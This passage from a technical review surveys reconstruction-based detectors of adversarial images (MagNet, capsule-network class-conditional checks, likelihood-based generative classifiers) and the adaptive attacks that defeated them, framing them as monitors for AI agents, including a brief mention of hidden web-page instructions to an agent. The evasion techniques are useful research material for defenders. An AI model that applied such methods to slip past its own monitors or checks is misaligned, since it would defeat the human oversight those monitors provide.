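Kim and Yoon based a fix on their noise experiment. They compare each new image with stored normal images, using features from a network pretrained on a large image collection, and add more noise the less similar it is. The flow then scores the noisy image. This put the likelihoods in the expected order for all ten pairs of image sets they tried. The method worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise. In that version, the flow receives information about the image only through the similarity score, so it is the pretrained features that distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

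Wang and colleagues doubt that a universal test exists and suggest designing each test for a particular problem, with some idea of which outliers to expect. This advice is reasonable for a factory with known kinds of defect but harder to follow for a monitor, since reconstruction checks were appealing because the defender would not need to know the attacks in advance.

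## MagNet: autoencoders guarding an image classifier

MagNet was an early test of whether a reconstruction check can withstand deliberate attacks, as opposed to unfamiliar images that get past it by accident. Meng and Chen used MagNet to protect two image classifiers, one for MNIST digits and one for CIFAR-10 photographs, but other researchers broke it in the same year.

### Detectors and a reformer

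Meng and Chen give two reasons why a classifier may get an altered image wrong. The image may lie far from the surface of normal images, where no category fits but the classifier still has to choose one. Or it may lie just off the surface, in a region where the classifier generalises badly. MagNet uses detectors to reject the distant images and a "reformer" to repair the near ones. It is named after the way a magnet pulls in nearby iron particles but cannot move distant ones.

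Some of the detectors are plain reconstruction checks. The MNIST version has two. One adds up the absolute differences between the pixels of the image and its copy (the L1 norm), and the other uses the Euclidean distance between them (the L2 norm). Each may flag at most 0.1% of clean validation images. The CIFAR-10 version has one, with a limit of 0.5%. Its autoencoder does not compress the image, because its inner layers hold as many numbers as the image does. Meng and Chen instead restricted it by training it to remove random noise added to the training images.

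The CIFAR-10 version also has two detectors that compare the classifier's answers. If *P* is the list of probabilities that the classifier gives to the categories for the input, and *Q* the list for the copy, these detectors compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

*JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)*, with *M = (P + Q)/2*.

The measure is zero when the classifier's answers for the input and its copy agree exactly, and it grows as they move apart. But a very confident classifier gives almost all the probability to one category for both images, so the difference nearly disappears. Meng and Chen therefore divide the classifier's raw scores by a "temperature" of 10 or 40 before turning them into probabilities. Suppose two categories score 20 and 10 for the input, and 20 and 16 for the copy. Without the temperature, the first category gets 99.995% for the input and 98.2% for the copy, a difference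 of about 2 percentage points. With a temperature of 10, it gets 73% and 60%, a difference of about 13 points.

MagNet rejects an image if any detector flags it. Otherwise the reformer, which is also an autoencoder, reconstructs the image, and the classifier receives only the reconstruction. A successful attack therefore has to stay below every detector's threshold and still fool the classifier after the image is reconstructed.

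### Results against attackers who ignored it

In the main tests, the attacker knew the classifier but not MagNet. The strongest attack, published earlier by Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier mislabel it. Its three versions measure the size of a change differently, and all three fooled the unprotected classifiers every time. Meng and Chen count an attack as handled if a detector flags it or the classifier labels the autoencoder's copy of the image correctly. The undetected rate is the share of attacks that are not handled.

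| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images classified correctly without MagNet | 99.4% | 90.6% |
| Clean images classified correctly with MagNet | 99.1% | 86.8% |
| Undetected rate, attack with small Euclidean distance | 0.5% | 6.3% |
| Undetected rate, attack with small change to every pixel | 0.2% | 17.0% |
| Undetected rate, attack that changes few pixels | 8.0% | 22.5% |

These are good results for a system trained without examples of attacks. The loss of 3.8 percentage points in accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images is a real drawback, though, because the defense runs on every input, whether or not anyone is attacking.

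The attack also has a "confidence" setting, which determines how strongly the classifier must prefer the wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, the reformer repaired most low-confidence attacks, and the detectors caught most high-confidence ones, which change the image more. Both were less effective at intermediate settings, which Meng and Chen called a window of opportunity for the attacker, though MagNet still handled more than 80% of attacks at every setting. They also acknowledged that their results might look good only because the attacks of the time were not powerful enough.

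### Eight autoencoders and a random choice

Meng and Chen say that MagNet does not withstand a white-box attacker. When they ran the same attack on the reformer and classifier together, every image it produced fooled the system. They doubt that any defence could avoid this, because a classifier with MagNet in front of it is still a classifier, and an attacker who knows all its parameters can treat it like any other. Adversarial examples exist for it unless it agrees with human judgement on practically every image.

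They proposed hiding the parameters instead, by analogy with cryptography. A good cipher is secure because it has very many possible keys and an attacker can do no better than try them one by one. MagNet would similarly keep a collection of autoencoders and pick one at random for each session or even each image, so an attacker who could not predict the choice would have to fool all of them.

To make the autoencoders differ, Meng and Chen trained *n* of them together on the loss

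*L(x) = Σ MSE(x, aeᵢ(x)) − α Σ MSE(aeᵢ(x), ā(x))*,

where MSE is the mean squared error, *aeᵢ(x)* is the copy from the *i*-th autoencoder and *ā(x)* is the average of all the copies. The first sum rewards accurate copies. The second rewards copies that differ from the average, and *α* sets its weight.

The test used eight autoencoders on CIFAR-10. Meng and Chen removed the detectors, because the published attack could handle only one network, and set the attack's confidence to zero. Removing the detectors made the attack easier, but low-confidence attacks transfer less well between networks, which favored the defender. Accuracy fell to about zero when MagNet used the autoencoder that the attacker had prepared for. It was above 90% with any other autoencoder and about 81% when MagNet chose one at random.

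The last figure mostly reflects how often the attacker guesses wrong, which is seven times out of eight (7/8 of 92.5% is 81%). An attacker who could submit ten different images, each with a 19% chance, would get at least one through about 88% of the time. More importantly, the attacker in this test targeted a single autoencoder and never tried to fool all eight.

### An attack on the whole collection

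Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tried that. They knew MagNet's design but not the parameters of the defender's 16 autoencoders, so they trained 32 of their own. For each image, they then looked for a single small change that would make the classifier give a chosen wrong answer on all 32 autoencoders' copies and keep every detector below its threshold. They made their detectors stricter than the real ones, flagging 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%, so that an image that passed them would have some margin against MagNet's.

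The images also passed the hidden autoencoders. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10, even though it had to produce a specific wrong answer that Carlini and Wagner had picked at random in advance, which is harder than causing just any mistake.

MagNet did force the attack to make larger changes. The mean Euclidean distance between the original and the altered image rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST, or 37%, and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10, or 50%. Similarly, the aware attacker in the three-dimensional example above needed a step two-thirds longer. If the CIFAR-10 change were spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, each value would shift by about 2.1 brightness levels out of 256 instead of 1.4, and few people would notice either shift.

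So the check forced the attack to change images more but didn't stop it. This matters only when the limit on an attacker's changes falls between what it takes to fool the unprotected classifier and what it takes to fool the protected one. With a limit of 0.35 on CIFAR-10, for example, a typical attack would fool only the unprotected classifier. Real attackers seldom face so tight a limit.

Carlini and Wagner also broke a similar defence from *APE-GAN* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2017). It uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to turn attacked images into clean ones while a discriminator learns to tell the results from the clean originals. Unlike MagNet, it needs examples of attacks for training. Shen and colleagues reported that, against the Euclidean version of Carlini and Wagner's earlier attack, APE-GAN cut the classifier's error rate from 100% to 1.5% on MNIST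 and to 30.5% on CIFAR-10. Their attacker knew the classifier but ignored the generator.

When Carlini and Wagner included the generator in the attack, they succeeded every time, with mean distances 6% larger on MNIST and 67% larger on CIFAR-10. They found that the attacked images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals, while the generator's supposedly cleaned copies were 5.8 away. The generator had amplified the tampering, making faint lines in the attacked images more pronounced. Reconstruction therefore may not pull an input back towards the normal data. The reconstructing network can itself be fooled, and a defence that passes its copy on to the protected model gives the attacker a second network to exploit.

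### Getting through without knowing about MagNet

Carlini and Wagner's attacker knew that MagNet was there. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, showed that an attacker can beat MagNet without knowing about it. They attacked the bare classifier and changed only how the attack measures the size of its changes to the image, adding the sum of the absolute pixel differences to the squared Euclidean distance. This cancels small changes to unimportant pixels and concentrates the tampering on the pixels that matter. Meng and Chen's results had already suggested this weakness, since MagNet did worst against the version of the earlier attack, out of three, that changes few pixels.

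At the best settings, about 90% of the new attacks got through on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10. The earlier attack succeeded 10% of the time on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10 against the same system. The 52% is much higher than anything Meng and Chen had reported, and Lu and colleagues say they could not reproduce the published results and had to train their own MagNet. Their version may therefore have been weaker than the original, but that would not explain why the new attack did so much better than the earlier one on MNIST, since both faced the same detectors.

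They also tried to strengthen MagNet. Giving the MNIST version the detectors that compare answers lowered the best attack success rate from 90% to 56%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 99.1% to 97.8%. Larger autoencoders, with 256 filters in a layer instead of 3, protected better against the earlier attack but did worse against the new one, which succeeded up to 94% of the time on both image sets. A plausible reason is that a network that copies normal images more faithfully also copies more of the tampering.

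### Why a hidden autoencoder is a poor key

An autoencoder that resembles the hidden one is nearly as useful to an attacker as the hidden one itself, whereas a nearly correct key to a good cipher is useless. All the autoencoders in a collection have learned to copy the same kind of image, and the classifier behind them is always the same. An attack that works on many of them therefore probably exploits what they have in common, so it is likely to work on the hidden one too. This is called transfer, and it means that the attacker can train their own collection instead of searching the defender's.

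More diverse autoencoders might help, but accurate ones can't differ much on normal images. If two autoencoders each copy a clean image to within a distance *r*, their copies can be at most 2*r* apart. Any useful disagreement therefore has to be on other images, such as attacked ones. Meng and Chen's loss rewards disagreement on the training images, which are all normal, so it works against accurate copying and affects the copies of attacked images only indirectly.

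Meng and Chen also suggested larger collections of autoencoders with different architectures, which neither they nor Carlini and Wagner tested. More recent evidence suggests that different designs would not be enough. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, attacked detectors that recognise AI-generated pictures by how well an image generator's autoencoder can copy them. They computed attacks on the autoencoder of one generator (Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 or Flux), and the attacks remained effective against detectors that used the others. These attacks raised the reconstruction error, because a generated picture passes for a photograph when its error is high, whereas an attack on MagNet must keep the error low while fooling a classifier. Raising the error may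 well be easier, so the result supports transfer between different autoencoders but does not show that every kind of attack would transfer equally well.

Secrecy still has some value because it forces the attacker to build a copy of the defence, and random choice is more effective when the defender limits the number of attempts. The idea has returned in checks for vision-language models such as MirrorCheck, which redraws an image from its caption. But tests of a secret defence mean little unless the attacker builds a copy of it. Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone claiming grey-box security run the attack against a copy of the specific defence.

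### Later detectors that claim to resist

Plain autoencoders also miss some attacks that were not designed to evade them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Example Detection by Disentangled Representation*, measured an AUROC of 0.505 for autoencoder detectors of MagNet's type against one standard attack on CIFAR-10. At a false positive rate of 10%, the detectors caught 9.9% of the attacked images, no better than flagging images at random. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder's ability to generalise, which lets it reconstruct slightly altered images as well as clean ones.

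Zhang and colleagues' own detector gives the decoder both the protected classifier's answer and a separate encoder's description of the image's remaining content. During training, the decoder learns to copy clean images when the two match and to produce a poor copy when the researchers swap in a wrong answer. An adversarial example has the same effect as a swap, because it changes the classifier's answer but leaves the content almost untouched. The classifier's mistake therefore causes reconstruction error, and training still requires no attacks. The AUROC on the same attack rose to 0.839, with 53.9% of attacks caught at a false positive rate of 10%.

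Zhang and colleagues say the detector is the first of its kind to resist adaptive attacks well. In their test, the attacker knew the whole system and spent about 20 steps optimising for both a low reconstruction error and a wrong answer from the classifier, with various weights on the two goals. When the weight on reconstruction was high, the classifier was still mostly right, and when that weight was low, the detector still separated attacks from clean images well. They plot the classifier's accuracy and the detector's AUROC separately, so readers can't tell what share of attempts beat both at once.

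A weighted-sum attack can also make a detector look stronger than it is. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, point out that such an attack may use its perturbation budget to push the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the right answer. Their attack works at each step on whichever goal it has not yet reached. It defeated four published detectors, including an earlier one by Tian and different co-authors that compares two classifiers and uses no autoencoder. The original tests of that detector found an attack success rate of at most 9%, but Bryniarski and colleagues reached 93% under the same perturbation budget, with a false positive rate of 5%. This does not prove that the disentangled detector would also fail, but it passed the same kind of test that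 had overstated the robustness of these others.

Similar claims have often proved wrong. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoAdvExBench* that later analysis had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples to be ineffective. One of them was SABRE, which filters and reconstructs its inputs. It appeared at a leading security conference in 2024 without a test against an adaptive attack. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) reduced its accuracy under attack to 0%. Its developers revised the code three times, and Carlini broke each revision.

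Adaptive attacks used to require an expert, which gave weak defences some protection in practice. Carlini and colleagues tested how much of this work AI agents could do, and in early 2025 the best agent broke 11 of 51 real implementations. Models have become far more capable since then, so defenders should no longer count on a shortage of skilled attackers.

Some newer work does include an adaptive test. *DEFUSE* (2026) looks for images with a backdoor trigger, a planted pattern that makes an image encoder misbehave, by comparing the content of each image with that of its reconstruction. When the attacker also optimised the image to match its reconstruction closely, the AUROC was 0.78. Adding random noise to the attacked images brought it back to 0.90, but the attacker had not planned for the noise, so the higher figure was again measured against an attack that ignores part of the defence.

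## Capsule networks: reconstructing an image from its predicted class

MagNet's autoencoders copy an image without using the classifier's prediction, so if the classifier labels a tampered 4 as a 9, the autoencoder can still produce a good copy of the 4. Class-conditional reconstruction, which Zhang and colleagues' detector also uses, makes the copy depend on the predicted class. If that class is 9, the decoder has to draw a 9, which is a poor copy of a 4. To get a good copy, the attacker would have to change the image until it looked like a 9.

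This also removes an assumption that MagNet relied on. *DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018), the first version of the work described here, points out that its check does not need adversarial images to lie off the surface of normal images, because even a normal 4 is a bad match for a drawing of a 9. In its examples, an attack made the classifier label a 6 and a 9 as "1", and both reconstructions looked more like a 1.

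### The capsule system

Qin, Frosst and colleagues developed the check for capsule networks in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019). A capsule is a group of units that outputs a vector, whereas a unit in an ordinary network outputs one number. The last layer has one capsule for each class. The length of a class capsule's vector gives the network's confidence that the class is present, and the direction describes how this particular example looks. Capsules in the layer below produce predictions, called "votes", of what each class capsule should output. Over several rounds, a procedure called routing gives more weight to the votes that agree with the class capsule's current output.

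A second, smaller network draws the copy. It receives the vectors of all the class capsules, with every vector except the winner's set to zero. In the original design for MNIST digits, each class capsule outputs 16 numbers, so the network has to draw 784 pixels from the identity of the class and 16 numbers. In training it always receives the capsule of the correct class, and it gets no practice at drawing an image from a wrong one. The reconstruction error is

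*r(x) = ‖x − g(v_c)‖*,

where *c* is the predicted class, *v_c* is the vector from its capsule and *g* is the reconstruction network. Qin and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the errors on clean validation images, which fixes the false positive rate at 5%. MagNet's MNIST detectors could each flag only 0.1% of clean images, so the two systems' detection rates are not directly comparable.

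They also built two ordinary convolutional networks for comparison. CNN+CR divides its last hidden layer into one group of units per class, sums each group to get that class's score, and passes only the group for the predicted class to the reconstruction network. CNN+R passes on the whole layer, so its reconstruction does not depend on which class was predicted. The three models have the same number of parameters and similar error rates on clean images, 0.6% to 0.7% on MNIST and 9.3% to 10.7% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

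### Attacks that ignored the check

The first tests used standard attacks that targeted only the classifier. One of them, projected gradient descent, changes an image in many small steps that make a wrong answer more likely, while keeping the change to each pixel within the perturbation budget. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 and a wrong target digit picked at random beforehand, it fooled the capsule network in 86% of attempts, with an undetected rate of 0%. Carlini and Wagner's smallest-change attack fooled the network in 99% of attempts, with an undetected rate of 2%. The undetected rate rose to 19% when any wrong digit counted as a success.

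The check did worse on more complex images. On Fashion-MNIST, 10% of the projected gradient attacks and 26% of the Carlini and Wagner attacks fooled the network and passed the check. On SVHN the figures were 46% and 90%, although neither attack was designed to evade the check. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the Euclidean distance, which is a poorer measure of visual similarity for colour images than for small greyscale ones.

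They also tested the check on Corrupted MNIST, a set of digits with blur, fog, stray lines and other damage that people can read through. For each of 17 kinds of damage, at most 4.1% of the images were both misread by the capsule network and accepted by the check. The result was most striking for changed contrast, where the capsule network misread 92.0% of the digits and the check flagged all of the misread ones, whereas CNN+R misread 73.4% and accepted about two-thirds of its mistakes. These rates cover only misread images, so they do not show how many damaged but correctly read digits the check would also have flagged, and an operator would have to deal with those alarms too.

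### The Reconstructive Attack

Qin and colleagues then attacked their own check. Each step of their Reconstructive Attack first changes the image to move it towards the wrong answer, then changes it again to reduce the error when it is reconstructed from the new class. One weight sets the relative size of the two changes. The table shows the results when the attacker knew the whole system and had to produce a particular wrong answer. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of successful attacks that the check caught.

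| Images | Model | Fooled the classifier | Fooled it and passed the check | Share of successful attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Capsule network | 50.7% | 33.7% | 34% |
| MNIST | CNN+CR | 98.6% | 68.1% | 31% |
| MNIST | CNN+R | 95.5% | 71.2% | 25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Capsule network | 53.7% | 29.8% | 45% |
| Fashion-MNIST | CNN+CR | 78.1% | 72.0% | 8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | CNN+R | 94.6% | 88.4% | 7% |
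| SVHN | Capsule network | 82.0% | 79.2% | 3% |
| SVHN | CNN+CR | 99.0% | 97.9% | 1% |
| SVHN | CNN+R | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.2% |

The last column makes sense only if both rates in a row come from the same attack. Qin and colleagues do not say this explicitly, but they tuned one weight for each combination of model and dataset and reported the worst case, which implies a single setting for each combination. Their paper also gives two different pairs of rates for CNN+CR on Fashion-MNIST. The table uses the pair from the appendix because the pair in the main text (89.8% and 84.4%) matches the appendix entry for a different attack and is probably a copying error.

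On SVHN, the check flagged 3% of the successful attacks on the capsule network, while by design it flags 5% of clean images. It was therefore less likely to flag a successful attack than a clean image, so it would have been useless as a warning.

The MNIST result is better, but only partly because the check detected attacks. Out of 100 attempts, about 49 failed to fool the classifier, the check caught 17, and 34 got through. Having to evade the check also made attacks fail more often, since 86% fooled the same network when the attacker did not have to keep the reconstruction error low. When any wrong answer counted as a success, the undetected rate rose to 37.9% on MNIST, 75.5% on Fashion-MNIST and 97.5% on SVHN.

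It is less clear how much the conditioning contributed. CNN+CR did somewhat better than CNN+R in these tests, but it did worse on MNIST when the attack only had to produce some wrong digit, with an undetected rate of 87.7% against 70.5%. The capsule network did much better than either CNN on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Conditioning did seem to help within capsule networks. On CIFAR-10, a version that reconstructed the image from all the capsules detected fewer attacks than the one that used only the winning capsule.

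Attackers who did not know the network's parameters, and attacked a substitute network of the same design instead, succeeded much less often. On MNIST, 1.0% of their targeted attempts got through. But they used a single substitute, and Carlini and Wagner had beaten MagNet's hidden autoencoders by attacking 32 substitutes at once.

### Hard to fool or hard to search

An attack can fail because no suitable image exists within the budget, or because the attacker didn't find it. In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) suspected that routing made such images harder to find. Attackers calculate how each pixel affects the network's answer, and routing may obscure that effect by repeatedly reweighting the votes. They therefore attacked the votes directly, before routing. This reduced the share of CIFAR-10 images that a capsule network still classified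 correctly under attack from 17.3% to 4.8%.

They then combined this with the Reconstructive Attack and counted any wrong answer as a success. The undetected rate was 67.1% on MNIST, 86.1% on Fashion-MNIST and 96.8% on SVHN. The MNIST figure is far above the 37.9% that Qin and colleagues reported, but the new attack explains only part of the difference. In Gu and colleagues' version of the system, even a projected gradient attack that ignored the check had an undetected rate of 33.1%, compared with 0% in the original tests. A fairer comparison uses only their version, where the Reconstructive Attack's undetected rate was 57.8% when aimed at the class capsules and 67.1% when aimed at the votes.

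Gu and colleagues also found that an attacker does not need to build a capsule network to fool one. On CIFAR-10, images computed against VGG19, an ordinary convolutional network, fooled their capsule network 80% of the time, compared with 46% for images computed against the class capsules of another capsule network. These images did not have to pass a reconstruction check, but the result gives reason to doubt that using a single capsule substitute was a strong test of whether keeping the network secret protects it.

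Any attack with two goals is also difficult to tune. Weighted-sum attacks can waste their perturbation budget, as described above. Bryniarski and colleagues add that a weight that suits the start of the search may not suit the end, and that progress on one goal can undo progress on the other. Besides the detector by Tian and co-authors, their attack showed that the robustness of three others had been greatly overestimated. At a false positive rate of 5% and a budget of 0.01 per pixel, attack success rose from 2% to 100% against a detector that uses planted decoy patterns to attract attacks. It rose from at most 13% to 83% against one based on the classifier's hidden layers, and from 3% to 98.8% against one based on differences between neighbouring pixels.

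None of the four reconstructs its input, so these results are not direct evidence about the capsule system. The Reconstructive Attack also differs somewhat from a weighted sum because it alternates between its goals, which Qin and colleagues found more effective than adding them together. However, it works on both goals at every step, even when the error is already below the threshold, so it may waste its budget in a similar way. A defender should treat the undetected rates in the table as minimums.

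Weak tests were common in this field. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best then known. Most had never been tested against an adaptive attack, and some had been tested against one that was probably too weak. Newer work often uses the attack by Bryniarski and colleagues as a standard test. The detector in *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (2022) fell to 13.8% in the worst case. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) trains the detector itself on adversarial examples, so it loses the advantage of learning from normal data alone.

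### Images that become what the classifier calls them

Qin and colleagues question whether every undetected image is a failure. They show a random sample of house numbers that an attack had altered to make the capsule network read them as 0 and the check pass them. Many look like zeros. On Fashion-MNIST, attacks on the capsule network succeeded mainly between classes that resemble each other, unlike attacks on the two convolutional networks. If people would also call an altered image a 0, it is no longer adversarial, and a check that passes it "is arguably behaving correctly". The undetected rates would then overstate the check's failures.

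A sample of pictures cannot show by how much. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, measured the effect with a stronger version of the system, which applies three tests and flags an image that fails any of them:

- The copy drawn from the predicted class must be close to the input, as before.
- No other class may produce a closer copy.
- The classifier must give the copy the same class as the input. Extra training encourages this for clean images.

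On CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 5%, an attack designed against all three tests fooled the classifier in 46.8% of attempts and had an undetected rate of 28.9%, so the tests caught about 38% of the successful attacks. This improves on two earlier detectors that use no reconstruction, which had undetected rates of about 98% against attacks designed for them. However, the attack on the new system was again a weighted compromise. It gave the second test no weight because trying to beat that test made the attack worse overall.

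They then showed altered house numbers to online workers, with five people labelling each image, and counted a label only where all five agreed. Of the undetected attacks computed on a substitute network, people read 69.7% as the digit the attacker was aiming for, compared with 14.3% for attacks on an ordinary convolutional network. The share was below 69.7% when the attacker knew the whole system, and more of that attacker's images went undetected. On CIFAR-10, the altered pictures did not reliably resemble the target class. The argument therefore applies to a good part of the failures on house numbers but to a much smaller part of those on photographs.

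Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give independent evidence that changes within a small budget can alter an image's true class. They altered MNIST digits to try to change what people saw. At a budget of 0.3, the same as in the capsule tests, 21% of automated attempts and 26% of manual ones succeeded. A classifier that kept its original answer for those images would be wrong.

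Those attempts could aim for whichever other digit was nearest, while the targeted attack on the capsule network had to reach a digit picked at random. Real changes of digit therefore probably do not explain all of the 33.7% undetected rate on MNIST. The estimate is rough because the automated search misses many possibilities. At a budget of 0.4, it succeeded 37% of the time, while people working by hand succeeded 88% of the time.

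*What You See is Not What the Network Infers* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) returns to this argument with a detector called ContraNet. One network extracts low-level features such as colour and texture from the input, and a generator combines them with the predicted class to produce a new image. A third network, trained to judge similarity, compares the new image with the input. Yang and colleagues report that images that get past ContraNet come to resemble the target class and gradually lose their malicious character.

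### When resemblance makes an input safe

This argument works for a monitor if the harm lies in what the input shows. Suppose a monitor screens uploaded pictures for weapons. If an attacker can get past it only by altering the picture until everyone sees an umbrella, the attacker has failed to upload a picture of a weapon.

The check does not work if the harm lies in what the input causes. In ContraNet's main example, a classifier mistakes a road sign about heavy vehicles for a speed limit of 80 km/h. If an attacker repaints the sign until it really looks like a speed limit, the classifier labels it correctly and the check does not flag it, but a car that obeys it may still drive too fast. Similarly, an attacker can make a web page with a hidden instruction for an agent look like an ordinary page, which helps the attacker if the agent still follows the instruction.

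Class-conditional reconstruction also needs classes whose members look alike. Sixteen numbers are enough to describe a 9 because nines differ in only a few ways. A monitor's main class is "harmless", which covers almost any screenshot, so a code that can reproduce all of them must encode nearly everything on the screen. The predicted class then hardly limits what the decoder can draw, and the decoder may reconstruct an attack as faithfully as a plain autoencoder would. Qin and colleagues described a related problem with photographs of several objects, where they thought it "misguided" to reconstruct the entire scene from the code for one class. Scoring the image by its likelihood under each class would not obviously help, since background and texture can outweigh the object in that score too. The method is better suited to a monitor with many narrow categories, such as one that first identifies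 which of a company's standard forms an agent is looking at.

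## What can and cannot be guaranteed in principle

Attackers who optimised against MagNet and the capsule networks defeated both, but those defences used small, imperfect generative models. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) prove in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* that even a model that describes normal inputs almost exactly does not guarantee that an altered image will either keep its correct label or have a low likelihood.

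Some models estimate the likelihood *p(x|y)* of an input *x* for each class *y*. Such a model can classify an input by choosing the class with the highest likelihood, and it can reject an input whose overall likelihood is low.

### A nearly exact model that fails on half its inputs

The proof constructs an artificial data set with two equally common classes, A and B, in a space with many dimensions. Most of class A lies in a thin shell just outside a ball of radius 1, and a small share lies inside the ball. Most of class B lies in a distant shell between radius 2 and radius 3, and an even smaller share lies inside the same ball. The model describes class B perfectly, and its only mistake about class A is to spread it evenly over the ball and the thin shell together.

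This mistake hardly affects the fit, because volume grows very fast with radius in high dimensions. In 100 dimensions, widening a ball's radius by 10% multiplies its volume by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. If the inner ball has radius 1 and the thin shell extends to radius 1.1, the ball makes up only 1/13,800 of the combined volume, so the model puts almost none of class A there. Suppose the inner ball actually contains 1% of class A and 0.1% of class B.

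| | True distribution | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of class A in the inner ball | 1% | 0.007% |
| Share of class B in the inner ball | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that a point in the inner ball belongs to class A | 91% | 7% |

The KL divergence between the data and the model is about 0.02 nats in one direction and 0.005 in the other, so by the usual measure the model fits the data almost exactly. But 99% of class A, which is nearly half of all inputs, lies in the thin shell, and an attacker can move any of these inputs into the inner ball with a step of at most 0.1. The moved input still most probably belongs to class A, but the model gives class B a probability of 93%. The move also raises the input's likelihood under the model about 15-fold, so a check for low likelihood would not flag it.

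The general theorem applies however close the fit must be, however small the attacker's step and however confident the mistake. In enough dimensions, some data set and model meet all three requirements and leave more than a third of inputs open to attack. This is possible because the model's mistakes lie in a region where data are rare, so training barely penalises them, but much of the data is only a short step from that region.

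The theorem shows that a good fit alone does not imply robustness, but it does not show that real images are arranged in this way. A two-sided likelihood test would catch the attack in this example, but it would also reject the 0.55% of normal inputs that lie in the inner ball.

### Fourteen nats among thousands

Fetaya and colleagues have a second argument, which does apply to real images. A likelihood depends on every pixel, and the class accounts for very little of it. With ten equally common classes, knowing the class improves the log-likelihood by at most log 10, or 2.3 nats, per image, so a model that ignores the labels does almost as well in training. When they trained Glow on CIFAR-10 for likelihood alone, it classified 56.8% of images correctly. Adding a separate reward for correct classification raised this to 83.2% but worsened the fit from 3.47 to 3.54 bits per dimension. The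 same change raised PixelCNN++'s accuracy from 25.5% to 85.8% and worsened its fit from 3.05 to 3.34.

Even a very confident classifier separates the classes by only a few nats. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 99.999%. The image's log-likelihood under that class then has to exceed its log-likelihood under each of the others by about

*log 10 + log(0.99999 / 0.00001) ≈ 2.3 + 11.5 = 13.8 nats*.

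(The paper gives "about 6", which is the same sum in base-10 logarithms.) At 3.5 bits per dimension, a whole CIFAR-10 image comes to about 7,500 nats, and this total varies between images by far more than 14 nats. An image paired with the wrong class therefore looks as normal as one paired with the right class. A threshold on class-conditional likelihood cannot make a 4 labelled "9" stand out, as the capsule networks' decoder was meant to do.

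### Digits, photographs and the blends between them

Fetaya and colleagues then attacked two versions of their Glow classifier, each with a threshold that rejects images of low likelihood. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack and the boundary attack, which uses only the system's outputs. The boundary attack starts from an image that already produces a wrong output and moves it towards the image under attack while keeping the output wrong. The table gives the share of attempts that produced a wrong output and passed the check, with a range where the two versions differ.

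| Images | Attack | Attacker ignores the check | Attacker knows about the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini and Wagner | 0–1% | 14–17% |
| MNIST | Boundary | 36–43% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner | 0% | 3–6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary | 67–72% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the boundary attack evaded the check every time with a total Euclidean change of at most 0.13, even though the threshold was strict enough to reject 21.4% of unmodified photographs. Someone who tested the check only with Carlini and Wagner's attack would have concluded that it worked.

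The better-informed attack's 0% success rate on MNIST does not show that the check is secure, because the attacker who ignored the check found undetected adversarial digits within the budget in more than a third of attempts. The better-informed attack failed because it could only pass through images that the check accepts, and it found no such route from one digit to another.

An interpolation test supports this explanation. Fetaya and colleagues took pairs of real images from different classes and gradually blended one into the other. For MNIST, the likelihood dropped along the way, and the check accepted every blend for only 0.5% of the 1,487 pairs. For CIFAR-10, the check accepted every blend for all 1,179 pairs, and the blends were on average slightly more likely than the real images at either end.

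The difference comes from how much of an image its class explains. If you know a picture shows a 7, you can guess most of its pixels, whereas "cat" leaves open the animal's pose, position and background. To test this, Fetaya and colleagues put MNIST digits on backgrounds cut from CIFAR-10. The classifier still got 98% of the digits right, but blends now passed, as they had with photographs. This is a problem for a monitor that reads screenshots, because the difference between harmless and harmful may account for very little of what is on the screen.

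Fixing the blends does not make a classifier robust, however. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) tested an early diffusion model that reached 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and fit the data better than Glow, at 3.11 bits per dimension. Across 500 pairs of images, the model's likelihood dropped for blends of the two, as it should. But a standard attack on 216 images, which changed each pixel by at most 8/255, reduced its accuracy to zero. The classifier could not reject images, so the experiment does not show how many of the attacks a likelihood threshold would have caught. Zimmermann and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the contrast with MNIST. Euclidean distance matches human perception poorly on photographs, and a robust generative classifier may need a short code, while theirs is as large as the image.

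### Diffusion models as classifiers

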